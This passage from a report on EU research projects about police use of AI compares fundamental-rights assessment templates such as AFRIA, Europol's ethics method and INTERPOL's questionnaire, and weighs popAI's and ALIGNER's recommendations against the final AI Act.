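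The matrix has also changed. In the 2025 book chapter, AFRIA combines the severity of the harm with the number of people affected, while in the 2024 paper it combines severity with likelihood. The chapter seems to describe an older version despite its later date, since it relies on a 2023 report and the templates were revised after the EU had agreed the final AI Act. The matrix in the 2024 paper fits the Act better, because the Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. But it no longer includes the number of people affected. If a tool wrongly flags 1% of the people it scores, the matrix can give the same result whether the force scores 50 people or 50,000. The written evaluation should therefore include the number of people affected.

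A more serious weakness is self-assessment. The team that fills in AFRIA works for the force that wants the system, and its members may have to tell a senior officer that an expensive purchase is unsafe. The law has the same weakness. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) notes that under Article 27 the public body assesses itself, with few procedural requirements beyond submitting the completed template. Casaburo and Marsh recommend taking advice from external experts, because police decision-makers cannot realistically have all the necessary knowledge. Letting those experts see the evidence and record their own ratings would be safer still.

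ALIGNER's order of work adds to the pressure, because by the time the team considers rights, its colleagues have already voted that the technology is useful and feasible, and may have spent months on it. The order has a practical reason, since a full rights assessment of every product on the market would waste effort. But a short legal check at the start would take perhaps an hour, and officers could still raise rights problems as "blocking factors" in the first vote.

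### Europol, INTERPOL and AP4AI

Europol published a different kind of method in February 2025. It has no scores. Riehle (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making When Assessing Technologies in Law Enforcement*, sets out its seven steps:

1. Describe the moral problem.
2. Collect the facts about the technology, its context and the law.
3. Map the views of everyone affected.
4. Identify the most important values at stake.
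5. Formulate possible solutions based on those values.
6. Examine whether each is right and what its consequences would be.
7. Summarise the reasoning and check that it is consistent.

The Strategic Group on Technology and Ethics developed the method by drawing on the work of clinical ethics committees, which advise hospitals on difficult cases. The method is better than AFRIA for deciding whether a force should want a system at all. One of its practice cases is measuring the risk of reoffending in gender-based violence, which is close to AFRIA's example. There, the method's third step would bring in the potential victim, who has a strong interest in an accurate prediction. AFRIA concentrates on the rights of the people the system assesses, so that interest is easy to miss. But AFRIA lists specific problems for a force to look for and makes someone responsible for fixing each one. A force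 could use Europol's method early on and AFRIA once it has a particular product in mind.

INTERPOL's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* is closer to AFRIA. It belongs to a toolkit that INTERPOL, the international police organisation, produced with UNICRI and revised in 2024. Users estimate how likely harmful events are and how they would affect individuals and communities. The questions are based on human autonomy, fairness and minimising harm. AFRIA defines impact by what the affected individuals experience, so INTERPOL's wording better captures harms such as a neighbourhood's loss of trust in the police. Casaburo and Marsh object that the questionnaire does not fully cover fundamental rights and gives too little guidance on what to do when a risk becomes real.

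Britain's College of Policing, which sets professional standards for officers, suggests the INTERPOL questionnaire to forces as one way to score risks. It says scores can help a force set consistent thresholds for accepting a risk, monitoring it, seeking outside expertise or avoiding it. Thresholds like these would improve AFRIA, provided a force set them before it knew the scores.

The Accountability Principles for Artificial Intelligence (AP4AI), which Europol published in 2022, are broader and concern who answers for a system and to whom. Casaburo and Marsh consider them too abstract for an Article 27 assessment. DIGIDEFENCE has twelve principles that closely resemble AP4AI's, and makes them practical by turning them into questions that users answer with "yes", "partially" or "no" and an explanation. One question is whether the organisation could achieve its purpose without AI. However,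 DIGIDEFENCE's section on Article 27 has only four questions, so AFRIA is much more thorough on rights.

### Have police forces used AFRIA?

*Periodic Reporting for period 2*, ALIGNER's final report on CORDIS, says that "several" law enforcement agencies have used the project's results, but does not name them or say whether any completed an AFRIA. ALIGNER's three police partners are the obvious candidates, but no police force appears to have published a completed assessment. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether AFRIA has ever led a force to change or reject a system. Operational secrecy may partly explain the lack of published assessments, though a force could publish its ratings and reasons without revealing how to evade the tool.

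ALIGNER's work may reach police indirectly, through standards. According to the same report, CBRNE Ltd passed the AFRIA findings to European and international standards bodies, which have taken them up. If the findings influence the final standards, suppliers might deal with some of the problems before a police force sees the product.

Other parts of government have more practical experience with rights assessments. The Government of the Netherlands (2024) reported on pilots of a similar instrument, the FRAIA. Its recommendations include updating the assessment as a project develops, making clear who owns the document, and coordinating assessments when several municipalities use the same algorithm. Police forces that buy the same product could likewise share the supplier's technical answers. Each force would still have to rate the risks itself, because the data, the officers and the people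 affected would be different.

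## Consulting citizens and police, and drafting recommendations

AFRIA and similar forms record what a police force thinks of its own system. popAI also consulted people outside the police, and both popAI and ALIGNER drafted recommendations based on what they heard. The EU was still negotiating the AI Act at the time, so some of their proposals can now be compared with the final law.

### How popAI gathered opinions

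popAI had 13 partner organisations from eight EU countries. One of them, the European Citizen Action Service (ECAS), outlines three methods of consultation in ECAS's *Recommendations towards a safe use of AI tools in the security domain* (2024).

The first was "social listening", in which the project screened the internet to see how people discussed AI in policing. This method finds opinions that researchers' questions haven't influenced. However, people who post about the police are seldom typical of the population, and their posts are easy to misread out of context.

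The second method was crowdsourcing. Citizens gave opinions and proposed solutions online, and visitors to the platform could then rank the solutions. The platform, ECAS's *popAI*, invites solutions that will make police AI tools "more accountable, less discriminatory" and respectful of privacy. Police use of the tools is a premise of this invitation, but participants could still suggest limits, and popAI's final recommendations include one outright ban.

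popAI also held "policy labs", where police, NGOs, policymakers and academics discussed AI together. Each session opened with a case study of a real type of police tool. Starting with a case is sensible, because an officer and a privacy campaigner who disagree about AI in general may still agree on how long one camera system should keep its recordings. ECAS does not list ordinary citizens or developers among the participants, so citizens and police seem to have given their views mostly in separate places.

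Neither ECAS nor popAI's final report on CORDIS gives the number of participants in any of these activities, so readers cannot tell whether a recommendation reflects the views of hundreds of citizens or only a few. A project repeating the exercise should publish the number of participants by country and group, and record who supported and opposed each proposal.

### From controversies to scenarios

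popAI also studied public controversies over police AI, including their history, and used them to write scenarios about the future. Trevisan, Troullinou and colleagues (2024) explain the method in *Deconstructing controversies to design a trustworthy AI future*. Researchers first identify the main policy challenges and the controversies around a technology. They then take each controversy apart, place its elements in future scenarios, and use the scenarios to test policy options and build a roadmap.

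Suppose the controversy is about software that predicts which children will offend, a subject that popAI researchers covered in a separate conference paper. Taking it apart would mean separating the dispute over accuracy from the disputes over who sees the prediction and what the label does to the child. A scenario might then follow a child whose score is still on file ten years later. A rule that deletes scores at 18 would help in that scenario, but a rule requiring more accurate predictions would not. (The scenario and the two rules are invented here for illustration.)

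Trevisan and colleagues argue that controversies bring in views from outside the mainstream and shift some power away from the people who usually shape policy. This is an advantage over expert workshops, which tend to settle on whatever most participants find plausible. But it usually takes a journalist, a campaign group or a court case to make a controversy public. A tool may never cause controversy if the people it harms do not know the police are using it, so researchers should also look for harms that nobody has yet protested about.

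### Toolbox, roadmap and hubs

popAI classified what AI does for the police and linked each function to its legal, ethical, social and organisational aspects. Casaburo and Marsh use a simple classification of this kind, with four functions: exploration (such as autonomous patrols), recognition (such as face recognition), communication (such as chatbots), and prediction and analysis. popAI made its own version interactive and put it in an online toolbox, along with educational videos and short briefs on technologies.

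popAI's ethics toolbox may be less practical than the project intended. CORDIS's list of popAI reports says it includes "practical assessment metrics" for police forces, but the final report mentions only the videos, the taxonomy and the briefs. Officers can learn about a technology from these, but will not get a judgement on a particular product.

popAI also wrote two roadmaps, one on compliance and certification and the other on trusted police AI up to 2040. The permanent European hub, for which its five trial hubs were a model, would combine a network of police, researchers, companies and civil society with the toolbox and with services such as training and policy labs. popAI expected it to outlast the project and to add tools from ALIGNER and STARLIGHT.

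### ALIGNER's survey of practitioners

Between May and August 2022, ALIGNER ran an online survey of people working in policing and law enforcement. Casaburo and Marsh report that 22% of participants did not use AI at all in their work and another 30% used it very little. Asked why use was limited, 24% named institutional or technical problems, such as poor digitalisation, complicated procurement or a lack of training data. The other 76% named social, legal or ethical obstacles, and 49% specifically cited fundamental rights and ethical constraints.

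Casaburo and Marsh give these results without a sample size. The combined figure of 52% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points with 50 respondents and about four with 500. Both calculations assume a random sample, which an open online survey rarely provides. People interested in AI are more likely to answer, so the true share of non-users could be higher. The survey shows that some practitioners saw law and ethics as obstacles, but it predates ChatGPT and is not a reliable estimate of AI use across European police forces.

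The 76% figure can be read in several ways, because an officer who names the law as an obstacle may believe that a tool is dangerous, that the rules are unclear, or that they are too strict. Officers with the first concern need a better tool, those with the second need guidance, and those with the third want different legislation. Casaburo and Marsh call the practitioners' concerns "more than justified" and offer AFRIA as a response, which would mostly help officers who find the rules unclear.

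### What the projects recommended

ECAS published popAI's recommendations in January 2024, grouped by the people they were for.

| For | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Police | Train officers before they use a tool and again after each update. Give every officer who uses AI a psychological evaluation. Restrict personal data to a small number of trained staff. Define which crimes and circumstances justify police hacking. |
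| Lawmakers | Harmonise rules on keeping data. Set up independent oversight bodies. Make police report on the data they use. Ban biometric categorisation. Inform people whenever police use their data, and let them withdraw consent. |
| Developers | Make human intervention possible at any time. Train systems on representative data. Check for discrimination from early development onwards, and ensure a "total absence" of it. |
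| Citizens | Give citizens access to guidelines on police AI, a say in the design of tools and in new laws, and a central platform for reporting violations of their rights. |

Some recommendations are more usable than others. A police force could turn the one on hacking into a written rule quite quickly. The one on psychological evaluation is much vaguer, since ECAS does not say what the evaluation should look for or what would happen to an officer who failed. ECAS also attributes the whole list to "participants" and does not rank it, even though the crowdsourcing platform asked people to rank solutions, so readers cannot tell which proposals citizens cared about most or whether the police in the policy labs accepted them.

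According to CORDIS, ALIGNER planned its first policy recommendations for the project's twelfth month and then updated them twice, and it updated its research roadmap four times. The final roadmap has nine policy recommendations and 19 areas for further research. One recommendation is to train officers to recognise the risks in AI systems, and one research area is how AI affects the fairness and transparency of judicial decisions, according to CORDIS's article on the project.

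The research example is a good choice because the harm could occur in two ways. Casaburo and Marsh warn that judges who rely too heavily on AI may become less impartial, and that defendants may not get enough information to challenge AI-assisted evidence. Researchers could study the first problem by giving judges the same case file with and without an AI assessment. For the second, they would need to examine what information defence lawyers receive in practice.

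Regular updates mattered because the law kept changing. ALIGNER's coordinator, Daniel Lückerath, said it was difficult to recommend AI policy while the EU was still developing the AI Act. After the Act was final, *The AI Act in a Law Enforcement Context* (Lückerath, Casaburo and Ullrich, 2025) examined the research needs that the Act raises for law enforcement. popAI had less chance to adjust because it ended in September 2023, before negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act that December.

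### Consent, bias and biometric categorisation

Three of popAI's proposals show how hard it is to turn public concerns into workable rules.

popAI wanted new laws to let citizens "easily withdraw their consent" and have their data deleted. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which governs personal data in policing, leaves little room for this. Under Article 8, police may process personal data only when this is necessary for a task that the law gives them. They do not normally need the person's consent, so there is nothing to withdraw. If there were, a burglary suspect could have the evidence deleted.

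The directive lets people ask whether the police hold data on them, see the data, have mistakes corrected, and have data erased if the police are processing it unlawfully. Police may refuse access if it would obstruct an investigation. popAI's related proposal to inform people whenever the police use their data needs the same exception, because immediate notice would warn suspects. Requiring police to inform people once the investigation is over, and setting dates for automatic deletion, would address much of the concern. Letting people withdraw consent also makes sense when they volunteer photographs or voice recordings to researchers for training a tool.

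The second proposal asks developers to ensure a "total absence of discrimination and/or bias", which no test can show. Suppose a force tests a face recognition system on 300 people from a minority group and finds no false matches. By a standard statistical rule, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, scanning 100,000 people from that group would produce about 1,000 false matches.

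More testing would not solve the problem, because there are several reasonable definitions of bias and a system often cannot satisfy all of them. Take a tool that predicts reoffending in two groups of 1,000 people, again with invented figures:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 200 | 100 |
| People the tool flags | 200 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 100 | 50 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 50 |
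| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 12.5% | 5.6% |

In both groups, the tool flags half of the people who will reoffend, and half of its flags are correct. Yet among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in group B to be flagged. Developers could equalise this rate only by making one of the other two measures unequal.

Developers also do not control every source of bias. Casaburo and Marsh list among the sources using a system outside its intended context and misreading its results, both of which can happen after the police receive it. A more realistic requirement would name the measures of bias, set a maximum difference between groups for each, and make the force keep checking after deployment. popAI's advice to include crime patterns in the training data also needs qualifying, because crime records reflect bias in policing.

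The third proposal was a complete ban on biometric categorisation by ethnic origin, gender, sexual orientation or other grounds of discrimination. Such systems put people into groups based on features like their face or voice. Article 5 of the AI Act bans those that infer a person's race, sexual orientation or sex life, their religious, philosophical or political views, or whether they belong to a trade union.

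Gender is not on that list. The ban also does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data, or categorising biometric data in law enforcement. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, give the harmless example of sorting images by hair or eye colour, but the exception is not limited to such features. *Secretive Security AI Agenda Sparks Concern Over Civil Liberties*, eucrim's summary of Jones and Lanneau's (2025) report *Automating authority* for the civil liberties group Statewatch, lists data categorisation by police among the Act's most worrying exceptions. popAI's ban would have been clearer, but taken literally, it might also have stopped police from filtering images by gender to look for a missing girl.

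### What civil-society groups wanted

Campaign groups asked for much more than popAI did. *Detailed recommendations*, the annex to the joint civil-society statement "EU policymakers – regulate police technology!", proposed changes to individual articles of the AI Act while it was being negotiated. The table compares the annex's main demands with the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Demand | AI Act |
|---|---|
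| Ban remote biometric identification in public places, both live and from recordings, without exception | Bans live use by police, with exceptions for finding certain victims, preventing serious threats and locating suspects in serious crimes. Use on recordings is high-risk but legal. |
| Ban all predictive policing, including predictions about places | Bans only some predictions about individuals |
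| Ban emotion recognition | Bans it at work and in education, with exceptions, but not in policing |
| Make police register high-risk AI in a public database | Requires registration, but in a section closed to the public |
| Apply the Act to national security | Excludes national security |

The groups also wanted to stop European companies from exporting banned systems. ALIGNER had raised the same problem in a talk at the European Commission's *CERIS Workshop on Artificial Intelligence in Security Research* (2023), where Casaburo pointed out that the draft Act would still let companies sell live identification systems outside the EU.

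popAI wanted the public to have access to guidelines and police reports on data use. A public register would go further by showing which systems each force has, so that journalists or lawyers could ask about a specific product. Such a register is needed in Poland, for example, where Fair Trials' *Law and Policy on the use of Artificial Intelligence by Police* (2024) found only limited information about how law enforcement uses new technologies. Police can reasonably object that a detailed register would help offenders avoid detection, so it could name each system and its purpose without revealing where or when police use it.

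popAI's policy labs may help explain its milder proposals, since police sat at the same table as NGOs. The campaigners did not have to agree anything with the police. Their demands are a better guide to what critics wanted, while popAI's could have shown where compromise was possible if it had recorded who agreed to what.

eucrim reports another concern, a "full exemption until at least 2031" for high-risk AI used by public authorities. This is too broad. As adopted, the Act gave AI in the EU's large border, migration and justice databases until the end of 2030 to comply, and other high-risk systems already in public use until August 2030. A force buying a new system could not rely on those extensions.

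### Did anyone take up the recommendations?

Most of the evidence comes from the projects themselves. ALIGNER's final report on CORDIS counts unnamed police forces, projects and standards bodies as users. It also mentions policy briefs given to decision-makers at events, which shows that the briefs were delivered but not whether they had any influence.

According to slides from the Commission's 2023 workshop, Casaburo's talk used popAI's legal taxonomy, which divides laws into those protecting human rights, those protecting data and those protecting people from the risks of AI. So at least one other project found popAI's work useful, although it was a sister project with a duty to cooperate. A representative of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC spoke on the same panel, which confirms that ALIGNER had contact with them but not that any standard contains ALIGNER's findings.

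Later work from STARLIGHT is less encouraging. Aramburu, García and colleagues (2026), in *From prototype to deployment*, set out a method for developing police AI, from the first meeting between a force and a developer to monitoring after deployment. Neither ALIGNER nor popAI is among the five EU projects and initiatives they list in their table of sources for the method. For the legal and ethical assessment before development, they chose AP4AI. This is only one paper, but it addresses the same subject as ALIGNER and popAI and comes from the project that was meant to work alongside them.

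Academic influence also appears small so far. The University of Luxembourg's repository lists no citations of the 2025 article by Lückerath and colleagues, though legal articles can take years to be cited.

The AI Act is weak evidence that lawmakers adopted popAI's recommendations. It includes part of the ban on biometric categorisation that popAI recommended, but the civil-society annex shows that the European Parliament had already put a similar ban in its negotiating position. Many organisations were lobbying for the same thing, and popAI's summary came out after the political agreement. The project's earlier events may have added to the pressure, but there seems to be no record of a lawmaker crediting it.

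There is no clear sign that any of the hub's five trial sites continued after popAI ended. The crowdsourcing page is still online, with no active questionnaires and a notice that the next one is coming.
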